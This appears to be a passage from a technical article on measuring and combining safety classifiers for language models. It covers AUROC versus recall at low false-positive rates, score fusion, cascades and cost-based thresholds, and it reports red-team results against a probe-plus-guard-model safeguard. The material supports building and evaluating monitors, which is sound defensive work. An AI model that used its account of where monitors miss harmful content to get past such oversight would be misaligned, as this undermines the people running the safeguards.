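| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B, with reasoning | 80.6% | 0.855 | 13.8% | 46.0% |
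| Fine-tuned Llama 8B, without | 76.9% | 0.884 | 40.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen-32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 0.882 | 24.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen-32B, without | 80.5% | 0.879 | 36.1% | 62.5% |

Reasoning made the fine-tuned model more accurate, but it cut recall by about two thirds at an FPR of 1% and from 19.8% to 3.7% at an FPR of 0.1%. Accuracy was measured at a threshold of 0.5, where the model with reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless text, more than most operators could accept. AUROC was higher without reasoning, which was the better mode at these low FPRs, but the gap of 0.03 gives little indication of a threefold difference in recall at an FPR of 1%.

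For Qwen-32B, an operator who needs a low FPR would choose the wrong mode by comparing AUROCs. The AUROC is slightly higher with reasoning than without, but recall at an FPR of 1% is a third lower. The two modes have equal recall only at an FPR of 15%, where both reach 78.1%.

The near-tie in Qwen-32B's average AUROC is partly an accident of averaging. Without reasoning, its AUROC was equal or higher on eight of the nine test sets and much lower on the ninth. Individual test sets make a cleaner comparison:

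| Test set | AUROC with / without reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR with / without |
|---|---:|---:|
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.943 / 0.943 | 48.8% / 57.0% |
| WildGuard, replies | 0.745 / 0.634 | 17.5% / 18.2% |
| HarmBench | 0.920 / 0.930 | 5.1% / 23.4% |
| AegisSafety | 0.886 / 0.927 | 29.3% / 24.6% |

On the HarmBench replies, the two modes differ by 0.01 in AUROC, but one has more than four times the recall of the other. On the last test set, the mode without reasoning has the higher AUROC but the lower recall. This is an exception, since reasoning hurts recall at low FPRs on most of the test sets, so an operator would still need to check the effect on their own data.

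Chegini's team also had another model, QwQ-32B, output a confidence score from 0 to 100. These scores ranked texts similarly to the probabilities of the verdict words, with an average correlation above 0.8. Yet at an FPR of 1%, recall was zero on several test sets. The researchers suspect that the model used too few different scores. Suppose 60% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones share the top score. The operator can flag all of them or none, so the only possible FPRs are 0% and 5% or more. The AUROC still counts each tied pair as half correct, which is equivalent to including the area under a diagonal line between these two operating points, even though no threshold can produce the points in between.

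### Measures of the low-FPR range

Partial AUROC restricts the average to the FPRs that an operator might use. If f is the highest acceptable FPR, then

partial AUROC = (1/f) · ∫₀ᶠ TPR(u) du

Dividing by f puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, though some researchers report the undivided area. The two extreme classifiers above both have an AUROC of 0.99, but partial AUROC up to an FPR of 1% is 0 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

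Partial AUROC still gives half its weight to the upper half of the range. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a version with the FPR on a logarithmic scale, running from 0.1% to 10%:

log-space AUROC = (1/ln 100) · ∫ TPR(u) du/u, for u from 0.001 to 0.1

The log-space version gives half its weight to false positive rates between 0.1% and 1%, a range that gets less than 1% of the weight in an ordinary AUROC. If the scores for each of the two classes follow a normal curve, raising the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the log-space version from about 0.51 to 0.81, so the log-space version shows the improvement at low false positive rates much more clearly.

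The simplest measure is the TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 0.1%. It shows operators what share of harmful examples they would catch at a false-alarm rate they can accept. It is noisy, though, because the threshold may depend on two or three harmless examples. The paper on segment-level coherence prefers the log-space average for this reason, but that average includes FPRs that a given operator may never use. A paper can easily report both measures, along with the number of harmless examples.

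An ROC plot with logarithmic scales on both axes can show the whole range of FPRs clearly. On an ordinary plot, everything below 1% takes up only the leftmost hundredth of the width. On a log-log plot, the stretch from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the stretch from 1% to 10%. Research on privacy attacks adopted this kind of reporting earlier. Chegini's team cites 2022 work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that attacks could have high average accuracy but fail to identify anybody at realistic thresholds.

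### Precision-recall area

Another popular alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. One way to calculate the area is to set the threshold at each harmful exchange's score in turn and average the resulting precision values.

Unlike AUROC, this area depends on the base rate. In the original seven-exchange example, the precision at the three harmful exchanges is 1, 1 and 3/4, which averages 0.917. (The AUROC is also 0.917, by coincidence.) If there were a thousand copies of each harmless exchange, the last precision would be 3 in 1,003 and the average would fall to 0.67, while the AUROC would stay at 0.917. A random ranking gets an area roughly equal to the base rate, whereas its AUROC is about 0.5. The figures OpenAI published for its moderation categories are therefore hard to compare without knowing how common each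 category was in the test data.

Many researchers believe that this area is simply the better measure when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that it isn't. (AUPRC is the precision-recall area.) If t is the score of a random harmful exchange, they show that

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) · average of [FPR(t) / share of all exchanges scoring above t]

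The important difference is dividing by the share of exchanges that score above t. That share is small when the threshold is high, so false alarms there count for more.

The eight exchanges from the isotonic regression example show the effect. Their labels, from lowest to highest score, were 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means harmful. Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order: the third and fourth, and the sixth and seventh. Correcting either pair raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. The precision-recall area rises from 0.77 to 0.80 if we correct the lower pair, but to 0.85 if we correct the higher one. McDermott's team proves that, in general, every such correction adds the same amount to AUROC, while corrections at higher scores add more to the precision-recall area.

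The choice between AUROC and precision-recall area depends on which mistakes matter, not just on how rare positives are. The team recommends precision-recall area when false positives are much worse than misses, which is closer to the situation of a filter that blocks only very high scores. It recommends AUROC when the use is unknown, and also when misses are very harmful, as in early cancer screening. The recommendation for screening is weaker, because AUROC gives no extra weight to the low scores that matter there. Following it would have led to the wrong choice for the breast-cancer results in *TRUST*.

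McDermott and colleagues also raise a concern about fairness. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%. Choosing changes by their effect on overall precision-recall area mostly improved the ranking in the first group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment it worsened the ranking in the second. A moderation team could face the same problem if harm is more common in one language than in another.

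The team also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed precision-recall area was better for rare classes. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't contain it.

### Is AUROC a coherent average?

Hand argued in 2009 that it is "fundamentally incoherent" to use AUROC as a summary of how good a classifier's decisions would be when the threshold isn't yet known. People often use it this way because it averages over all thresholds.

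Hand's argument starts from the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms. If a missed attack is as bad as k false alarms, the best threshold on a calibrated score is 1/(1 + k). An analyst who doesn't know k could consider a range of values, find the loss at the best threshold for each, and take a weighted average. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind, with each threshold weighted by the share of exchanges that score near it, so the weights come from the classifier.

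Suppose one classifier's calibrated scores are mostly near 0 or 1 and another's are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. AUROC then mainly reflects how the first performs when one kind of error is far worse than the other, and how the second performs when the two are about equally bad. But the harm from a missed attack doesn't depend on which classifier missed it. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person. He proposed replacing AUROC with the H measure, which weights the relative severity of the two errors the same way for every classifier.

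Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that operators always find the best threshold. They instead imagine an operator who picks an exchange at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If every balance of costs is equally likely, then with a base rate of π the expected loss is

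2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2

This falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the weights no longer depend on the classifier. Flach's team adds that the H measure is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that the H measure's default weights are also arbitrary.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the algebra, and their own formula for the expected share of correct decisions equals one minus the loss above. They agree that AUROC is coherent when thresholds are chosen this way, but say it "would appear to be inappropriate", because it treats flagging almost nothing and flagging almost everything as equally likely.

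The second objection is decisive for a safety filter. The formula takes its threshold from a random exchange, which no operator would do. Such a threshold flags half of all traffic on average, so even a perfect ranking barely lowers the loss. With one harmful exchange in 10,000, the loss is 0.5000 for a random ranking and 0.4999 for a perfect one.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos also discuss a situation closer to real safety work, in which a team can review only a fixed share of cases. Different classifiers can then reasonably have different thresholds, so the charge of incoherence doesn't apply. But a team that knows it can review 0.1% of traffic should compare classifiers at 0.1%, not average over every possible share. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) give a general rule, which is to work out how the operator will choose the threshold, given what they will know at the time, and compare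 the classifiers' expected losses under that method.

### Where AUROC is useful, and how precise it is

None of this affects AUROC as a measure of ranking. Flach and colleagues point out that the chance of ranking a random pair correctly means the same thing for every classifier. AUROC needs no threshold or calibration, so it works well for early questions, such as which layer of a model a probe should read or whether the activations contain any signal.

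AUROC also ranks two classifiers reliably when one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere. As *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) notes, the classifier with the higher curve is then better at every threshold and has the larger area. But a larger area doesn't guarantee that a classifier is better at every threshold, because curves often cross. Hand cites a 1998 comparison in which only one of ten datasets had a single classifier that was best everywhere.

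An AUROC from a small test set also has a sampling error. For each harmful exchange, take the share of harmless exchanges that it outscores. The AUROC is the average of these shares. If there are thousands of harmless examples, nearly all of the error comes from the harmful ones, so

standard error ≈ (standard deviation of the shares) / √N₊

For two normal curves with an AUROC of 0.99, the standard deviation of the shares is 0.035. With 50 harmful examples, the standard error is therefore about 0.005, and a rough 95% range runs from 0.98 to 1.00. A widely used formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 assumes differently shaped distributions. With many harmless examples it simplifies to

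standard error ≈ A · √[(1 − A) / ((1 + A) · N₊)]

where A is the AUROC. This gives 0.010 for the same case, twice as much. For an AUROC of 0.90, the two methods give 0.021 and 0.029. It is better to calculate the standard deviation from the actual scores than to rely on either assumption, although with 50 examples one exchange can change the answer. If 49 harmful exchanges outscore every harmless one and the fiftieth lands in the middle of them, the AUROC is 0.99. Without that exchange it would be 1.00, with an apparent standard error of zero.

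These formulas assume independent examples, and they apply to one classifier at a time. Two classifiers tested on the same exchanges share much of their sampling error, so comparing them requires a paired test.

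## How are several classifiers combined, and what does AUROC say about the result?

Rescaling one classifier's scores doesn't change its own AUROC, but it can change the order of the totals when an operator adds those scores to another classifier's. A calibration error in one classifier can therefore cause ranking errors in the combined score. A combiner, the rule that merges several scores into one, can even produce a score that performs worse than the better of two useful classifiers.

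### Adding scores on different scales

Suppose monitor A's logits average 1 on harmful exchanges and −1 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Monitor B's average 5 and −5, with a standard deviation of 10 in each class. Within each class, the two monitors' scores are normally distributed and independent of each other, so once we know whether an exchange is harmful, A's score doesn't help predict B's. The class averages are two standard deviations apart for A and one for B, so the earlier formula, Φ(d/√2), gives AUROCs of 0.92 for A and 0.76 for B.

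The obvious way to combine the two classifiers is to average their raw logits. The class averages are then 6 apart and the standard deviation is √(1² + 10²)/2, or 5.02, so d is 1.19 and the AUROC is 0.80. This ranking is much worse than A's alone because B's logits are ten times as noisy as A's, and that noise dominates the average.

The remedy is to convert each logit to a log likelihood ratio before adding. For normal curves this takes one line per monitor:

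A: [(a + 1)² − (a − 1)²] / 2 = 2a

B: [(b + 5)² − (b − 5)²] / 200 = 0.1b

A's raw logits are half as large as they should be, and B's are ten times too large. Correcting both gives the sum 2a + 0.1b, which has class averages 5 apart and a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. So d is 5/√5, or 2.24, and the AUROC is 0.94.

| Score | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor A | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
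| Monitor B | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| Average of raw logits | 0.80 | 13% | 3% |
| Average after dividing each by its standard deviation | 0.93 | 42% | 17% |
| Sum of log likelihood ratios | 0.94 | 46% | 20% |

Dividing each score by its standard deviation within a class provides most of the benefit. It puts the monitors on a common scale, but it gives them equal influence even though A is better.

### Why likelihood ratios are the right thing to add

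The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, shows that no other combiner can do better than the likelihood ratio. Suppose an operator may wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges and has to decide which pairs of scores (a, b) to flag. Flagging a pair adds f₀(a, b), its probability among harmless exchanges, to the false positive rate, and adds f₁(a, b), its probability among harmful ones, to the true positive rate. The operator catches the most harmful exchanges by starting with the pairs that have the highest likelihood ratio, f₁/f₀, and working down until the false positive rate reaches 1%.

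To prove it, call this rule R, let k be the ratio at which it stops, and let S be any other rule with an FPR no higher than R's. Wherever R flags and S doesn't, f₁ is at least k times f₀. Wherever S flags and R doesn't, f₁ is at most k times f₀. Adding up all the pairs on which they disagree gives

TPR(R) − TPR(S) ≥ k · [FPR(R) − FPR(S)] ≥ 0

The same ordering of pairs is best at every FPR, so its ROC curve is never below any other combiner's and its AUROC is the highest possible.

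If the monitors are independent within each class, the probability of a pair is the product of the two separate probabilities. The likelihood ratios then multiply, and their logarithms add:

log-odds of harm = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio of A + log likelihood ratio of B

The prior appears once in this sum, but adding two calibrated log-odds counts it twice, which causes a large error when harm is rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and two independent classifiers each give the same exchange a calibrated 1% probability of harm. Each result corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 101. Together they raise the odds of harm from 1:9,999 to 10,201:9,999, a probability of 50.5%. Adding the two log-odds without removing the extra prior gives about 0.01%, and averaging them gives 1%.

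A cruder method flags an exchange if either classifier flags it, without combining their scores. Two independent classifiers that each catch 60% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 0.1% would together catch 84%, but at an FPR of 0.2%. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, one classifier at that same 0.2% FPR would catch 68%, and adding the two classifiers' log likelihood ratios would catch 97%. The either-or rule misses exchanges that get only moderately high scores from both classifiers.

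### Counting the same evidence twice

Real classifiers are rarely independent. In the extreme case, an operator unknowingly runs two copies of the same classifier. If a copy gives an exchange a 90% probability of harm at even prior odds, its likelihood ratio is 9. Treating the copies as independent gives odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%, although the second copy adds no information. AUROC can't detect this error because doubling every log likelihood ratio keeps the exchanges in the same order.

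Most pairs of monitors have partly correlated scores. Suppose two monitors are each as good as monitor A, and their scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ within each class. The correct combined log likelihood ratio is then the sum of their individual log likelihood ratios divided by 1 + ρ.

| Correlation within each class | Correct multiple of the sum | AUROC of the pair | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
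|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.977 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.949 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.927 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.921 | 14% |

Correlation between two monitors reduces the gain from adding the second and makes the simple sum of their scores overconfident. AUROC reflects the smaller gain but not the overconfidence. The correlation has to be measured separately within the harmful and harmless classes, because two good monitors will always be correlated over all exchanges, since both score harmful ones higher.

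### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression can learn the weights and correct for correlation in one step. Given n scores for an exchange, it fits

log-odds = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ

to labelled exchanges by minimising the cross-entropy loss. With a single score, this is Platt scaling. Brümmer and de Villiers built it into their speaker-recognition toolkit with a loss very similar to Cllr. Because that loss penalises miscalibration, the fused score comes out calibrated, at least on data like the calibration set. With enough data from monitors A and B, the fit would find the weights 2 and 0.1. With two copies of one classifier, only the total of the two weights affects the result, so the fit doesn't count the evidence twice.

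Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues' forensic study, *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), used this method to judge whether the same person wrote two blog posts. Five of its systems used features such as comma placement, and two used language models' representations of the text. Fusing systems of both types strengthened the likelihood ratios that supported the correct answer, weakened the misleading ones and kept the calibration excellent. The best combination had a Cllr of 0.325. The researchers divided 2,287 blog authors into five batches, so nobody whose posts helped to fit the weights also appeared in the test.

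A fitted combiner can give a useful classifier a negative weight. Suppose one monitor has a d of 2, another has a d of 1, and their correlation within each class is 0.6. The best weights are then 2.19 and −0.31. The combiner uses the weaker monitor mainly to estimate the noise the two share and subtract it from the stronger one's score. Adding the weaker monitor raises the AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.923, and a higher score from it makes an exchange look safer. A safety team would usually do better to drop that monitor, or to refit the weights with none allowed below zero.

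*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of how to detect an image classifier's mistakes, found something like this. The inputs to the fusion included the classifier's confidence in its answer and its entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many answers. The fit gave confidence a positive weight, so at a given entropy, higher confidence meant a higher estimated chance of error. Gogulapati points out that the sign of this weight can only be interpreted together with the other inputs.

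The more important result of that study is that fusion made the ranking worse:

| Score | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---:|
| Confidence | 0.9230 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 |
| Distance from typical images of the predicted class | 0.8224 |
| Confidence and entropy, fused | 0.9235 |
| All three, fused | 0.8814 |

This result needs explaining, because the fit could have given the distance score a weight of zero. Gogulapati suggests it happened because logistic regression optimizes likelihood rather than ranking. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees the best ranking only if the combiner gets the likelihood ratio right, which a weighted sum of these inputs may not be able to do. The fusion set also had only 76 errors among its 1,000 images. The study shows that fusion can hurt, but it used one network, trained once on one dataset, so it can't show how often this happens.

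When labels are few, averaging scores on a common scale with equal weights is a strong alternative. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and reports that simple averages are surprisingly hard to beat. Forecasters call this the "forecast combination puzzle", because optimal weights should do better in theory. One reason they often don't is that estimating them introduces error that can outweigh their benefit. The review also finds that combining helps little when the forecasts rely on mostly the same information, and that inaccurate forecasts can make the average worse. Most of this evidence comes from forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, but the argument about estimation error applies to classifiers too.

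### Averaging calibrated probabilities

Averaging the probabilities from separately calibrated classifiers requires no further fitting, but the average is no longer calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan prove this for forecasts in general in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), extending a result they and others had already established for yes-or-no events.

For two classifiers, a short calculation shows why. Let y be 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, let p and q be the two calibrated probabilities, and let m be their average. Because the average of y at each value of p is p itself, the covariance of p with y equals the variance of p. The same is true of q. It follows that

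Cov(m, y) = ½Var(p) + ½Var(q) = Var(m) + ¼Var(p − q)

The best straight line for predicting y from m has a slope of Cov(m, y)/Var(m). That slope would be 1 if m were calibrated, but it is greater than 1 whenever p and q differ. The averages are therefore not extreme enough, so harm is more common than the high averages indicate and rarer than the low ones indicate.

The correct way to combine two classifiers' scores depends on how the classifiers are related, so no fixed formula can replace labelled data. Suppose two independent classifiers each give 0.9 to 90% of harmful exchanges and 0.1 to the rest, and do the reverse for harmless ones. If half of all exchanges are harmful, both classifiers are perfectly calibrated. When both give 0.9, their average is 0.9, but 98.8% of those exchanges are harmful. If the classifiers were copies of each other, only 90% would be.

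An engineer should therefore recalibrate after combining, even if every member was calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan do this with the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through a beta cumulative distribution function with fitted parameters. Platt scaling on the log-odds of the average is a simpler option.

The theorem still allows averaging to improve calibration in some cases. Gneiting and Ranjan note that members are often overconfident in practice, and averaging can partly correct this overconfidence by making forecasts more cautious.

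### A probe and a guard model together

Anthropic's two-stage system, described earlier, combines a linear probe with a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For the exchanges it escalates, it computes

final logit = 0.55 · (probe logit) + 0.45 · (guard model logit)

Each classifier's contribution depends on both its weight and how widely its logits vary. In the two-monitor example, A's weight is 20 times B's (2 versus 0.1), but A moves the sum only twice as much as B does.

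Cunningham and colleagues chose this pair after testing combinations of three classifiers: a probe, the Haiku-based guard model, and a guard model about a third of its size. They tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. At their usual refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, they counted the harmful replies that each option let through, rather than comparing AUROC. The probe combined with the larger guard model missed the fewest, clearly fewer than either did alone. Combining the two guard models takes more compute and brought only a modest gain.

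The researchers attribute this benefit to the probe making different mistakes from the guard models. As the correlation table above shows, the rank correlation on the same attack exchanges was lower between the probe and the larger guard model than between the two guard models. This is plausible, since the probe reads the internal activations of the model it protects while the guard models read text. But these correlations are only half of the evidence needed because they come from attacks. How many false alarms a combination raises depends on whether its members also give high scores to the same harmless exchanges. Chegini's team reports a similar benefit from merging one model's scores with and without written reasoning.

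The researchers picked the best weight for each pair on the same exchanges that they used to report the result. This biases the comparison in favour of combinations, because single classifiers have no weight to tune. The bias is probably small, since each pair has only one weight, and equal weights did nearly as well for the pairs that included the probe.

Classifiers with the same refusal rate on WildChat can also have different refusal rates on other harmless text. At the same WildChat refusal rate, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did, so an operator with many scientists among its users might prefer a different weighting.

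In about 198,000 attempts against the full system, testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier two-stage system without a probe. At that rate, they would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none about half the time, so the difference in robustness could be due to chance. The new system also refused slightly more real traffic (0.050% against 0.036%), which may have helped it resist attacks. The evidence that it reduces computation about eightfold is much stronger.

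### Scoring a cascade

Engineers call a two-stage system like this a cascade. Its scores don't all mean the same thing, which makes its AUROC hard to interpret.

Suppose the Anthropic-style system above escalates exchanges with a probe logit over −1. The student's question about the Equifax breach gets 0 from the probe and −6 from the guard model, so its final logit is −2.7. Another exchange gets −1.5 from the probe, so it is not escalated and keeps that score. In an AUROC calculation, the unchecked exchange ranks as more suspicious than the one the guard model cleared. That order can be correct only if −1.5 from the probe alone and −2.7 from the pair are both calibrated log-odds. To get one meaningful ranking, an engineer has to calibrate the two routes separately.

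Distinctions that don't affect a cascade's decisions can also raise its AUROC. Suppose the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the system can block only what it has escalated. Moving the final threshold can never raise the TPR above 95%, so the system's ROC curve stops there. To get an AUROC, the tester has to extend the curve using exchanges that the system has already let through. With a perfect second stage, the AUROC is 0.974 if the tester treats all of those exchanges as tied and 0.998 if the first stage ranks them perfectly, even though the system makes the same decisions in both cases.

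A classifier's AUROC will usually be lower on escalated exchanges than on all traffic, because the first stage has filtered out most of the easy harmless ones. An AUROC from testing the second stage on escalated exchanges therefore can't be compared with one from an ordinary test set.

It is clearer to report what the whole cascade does. If its second stage flags 90% of the harmful exchanges that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones, then

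TPR = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

FPR = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

The tester can also report the share of traffic escalated, which determines most of the cost. Running both stages on every test exchange lets the tester calculate these figures afterwards for any pair of thresholds.

AUROC is less misleading when a cascade escalates nearly everything. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) tested a cascade of two small models that judge whether a scene in an image is safe. The cascade ran the second model on the 90% of cases where the first was least certain. Its average AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.836 for running both models on every case, and it used about a quarter less computation. Anthropic's system escalates far less, about 5.5% of its traffic.

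### Does the combination beat its best member?

A combiner should be compared with its best single member, since an operator could use that one instead. Barrios and Barrios show that this comparison can easily mislead. They scored 14 open models on several benchmarks and tried all 91 possible pairs, averaging the two models' standardised scores. They used two benchmarks as development data for choosing a pair and three others for testing. The table shows average AUROCs.

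| Model or pair | Development | Test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 0.715 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.754 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and LFM2.5-VL-3B | 0.707 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B | 0.678 | 0.836 |

The pair with LLaVA was the best of the 91 pairs on the development benchmarks, but it did worse than Qwen3.5-9B alone on the test benchmarks. LLaVA had ranked scenes well in development but was close to chance on one test benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.553. A more sophisticated weighting scheme wouldn't necessarily have helped. When the researchers weighted models by how much they agreed with the others, LFM2.5 got its lowest weight on the three benchmarks where it was the best model.

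They also chose the last pair in the table in advance, because it did best on the development data among pairs of models small enough for a limited memory budget. On one test benchmark, its AUROC was 0.898, 0.038 above that of its better member, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.053. Its average lead across all three benchmarks was 0.036, but that calculation treats the choice of pair as fixed. When the researchers repeated the choice in each resample of the data, the average gain fell to 0.005, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.041. That pair may well be good, but the data don't show that this way of choosing pairs reliably beats using one model.

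Accuracy can exaggerate the benefit of combining for a different reason. Standardising the scores also shifts them, which moves the threshold. On the same benchmark, the better member was 72.8% accurate and the pair was 82.3% accurate. Moving the better member's threshold to its average score raised its accuracy to 79.0%, so about two thirds of the apparent gain was available without a second model.

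### Testing the difference in AUROC

Once the weights are fixed, DeLong's test can show whether the combiner's AUROC is higher by more than chance would explain. It divides the difference between the two AUROCs by an estimate of its standard error, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes. For each harmful exchange, let D be the difference between the two classifiers in the share of harmless exchanges that it outscores. For each harmless exchange, let E be the corresponding difference in the share of harmful exchanges that outscore it. Then

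z = (AUROC₁ − AUROC₂) / √[Var(D)/N₊ + Var(E)/N₋]

A z beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance.

Accounting for the pairing can determine whether a test detects a real improvement. Suppose a test set has 200 harmful exchanges and so many harmless ones that the E term is negligible. The shares have a standard deviation of 0.13 under each classifier, roughly as for monitor A, and a correlation of 0.8 between classifiers. A difference of 0.02 in AUROC then has a z of 3.4. If the tester treated the two AUROCs as coming from separate test sets, z would be only 1.5, and the tester would miss the improvement.

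DeLong's test assumes that both classifiers were fixed before anyone looked at the test data. A combiner whose weights were fitted on those data breaks this assumption. Medical researchers often ask a similar question when they test whether adding a new marker to a model improves its predictions. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (2011) found "serious validity problems" with comparing AUROCs in this way, and recommended testing instead whether the new marker's weight is zero.

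In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (2013), Chen, Samuelson and colleagues replied that the earlier simulations had misused DeLong's test by training and testing on the same data. In their own simulations with fixed models and fresh test data, the test found a false difference about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. Tests of the weight were less reliable in small samples. With 60 negative and 30 positive cases, two common versions gave false alarms 10% and 8% of the time instead of 5%.

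Chen's team also points out that testing the weight checks whether the new signal contains any extra information, while DeLong's test checks whether one finished model ranks cases better than another. DeLong's test is closer to what an operator choosing between two systems needs to know.

Even a clear gain in AUROC may not improve detection at the FPR the operator intends to use. The tester can set each system's threshold for that FPR on separate harmless data, then apply McNemar's test, which counts only the harmful test exchanges that one system catches and the other misses. If the combiner alone catches 30 and its best member alone catches 12, the difference is 18, with a standard error of √(30 + 12), or about 6.5. That is strong evidence for the combiner, provided both thresholds actually give the same FPR.

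Calibration can also change whether a combiner or a single classifier scores better on log loss or Cllr, so the tester needs to recalibrate both on the same held-out data before comparing them. *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target* (2026) reports that, for forecasts given as ranges, fusing sources did worse than using the best single source in 17 of 32 comparisons before calibration, but in only 9 afterwards. A rule that used development data to decide whether to fuse picked the better option in all 32. An operator can likewise keep the single classifier whenever the combiner fails to beat it on held-out exchanges.

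## Why does a high AUROC not rescue a badly chosen threshold?

A filter acts at one threshold, but its AUROC is the same wherever that threshold is set. To judge a threshold, an operator has to decide how bad a missed harmful exchange is compared with a false alarm. The operator can then find the best threshold, and the loss from using any other, in a short calculation. That loss can be larger than the benefit of switching to a better classifier.

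### The threshold that minimises cost

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If an exchange has probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, and allowing it has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The system should then block an exchange that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, because the 0.2% chance of harm is above the threshold. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be best to act as if the less probable answer were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

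Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express either in money. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if misses and false alarms are equally bad. Elkan's full version of the rule also includes the cost of correct decisions. If a person reviews everything the system flags, a correct flag takes as much of the reviewer's time as a false alarm, and the threshold becomes the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. When a miss is 1,000 times worse than a review, including the cost of correct flags only moves the threshold from 1/1,001 to 1/1,000.

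The rule needs a p that is calibrated for the operator's own traffic. Because the odds of harm are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, we can also write it as a condition on the evidence alone. With a base rate of π, flagging is cheaper when

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) · (1 − π) / π

If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the right-hand side is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. The system should flag an exchange if its score is at least ten times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones.

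On the ROC curve, this condition puts the best operating point where the slope is 10. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the score there, because lowering the threshold past a score raises the TPR and the FPR in proportion to how common that score is in each class. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the curve is steeper than 10, because the extra harm caught outweighs the extra false alarms, and it stops being worthwhile once the curve is flatter. In a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, a percentage point of TPR is one harmful exchange, and a tenth of a percentage point of FPR is about 1,000 harmless ones. At a slope of 10, the benefit of catching that one harmful exchange equals the harm of flagging those 1,000 harmless ones.

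### What different thresholds cost

The table shows the total loss from errors on those million exchanges, in units of one false alarm. We count a miss as 1,000 false alarms and assume, as before, that the scores in both classes follow normal curves with equal spread.

| Classifier and threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC 0.99, best threshold | 9,500 | 17.2 | 26,700 |
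| AUROC 0.99, default of 0.5 | 50,000 | 5.0 | 55,000 |
| AUROC 0.99, FPR of 0.001% | 10 | 83.5 | 83,500 |
| AUROC 0.97, best threshold | 14,100 | 32.1 | 46,200 |
| No classifier | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |

In the second row, a developer trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and left the threshold at 0.5. On that scale, 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, but the best threshold is 0.91, which corresponds to a ratio of 10. In the third row, an operator who worries about annoying users allowed only ten false alarms in a million exchanges, so the system misses most of the harm.

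At its best threshold, the classifier with an AUROC of 0.97 has a lower cost than the one with an AUROC of 0.99 has in either of these rows. Raising the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.99 lowers the cost by 19,500 if both classifiers use their best thresholds, but leaving the better classifier at the default threshold adds 28,300. An AUROC of 0.999 could make up for the default by bringing the cost at 0.5 down to about 15,900, but at an FPR of 0.001% the cost would still be about 45,800.

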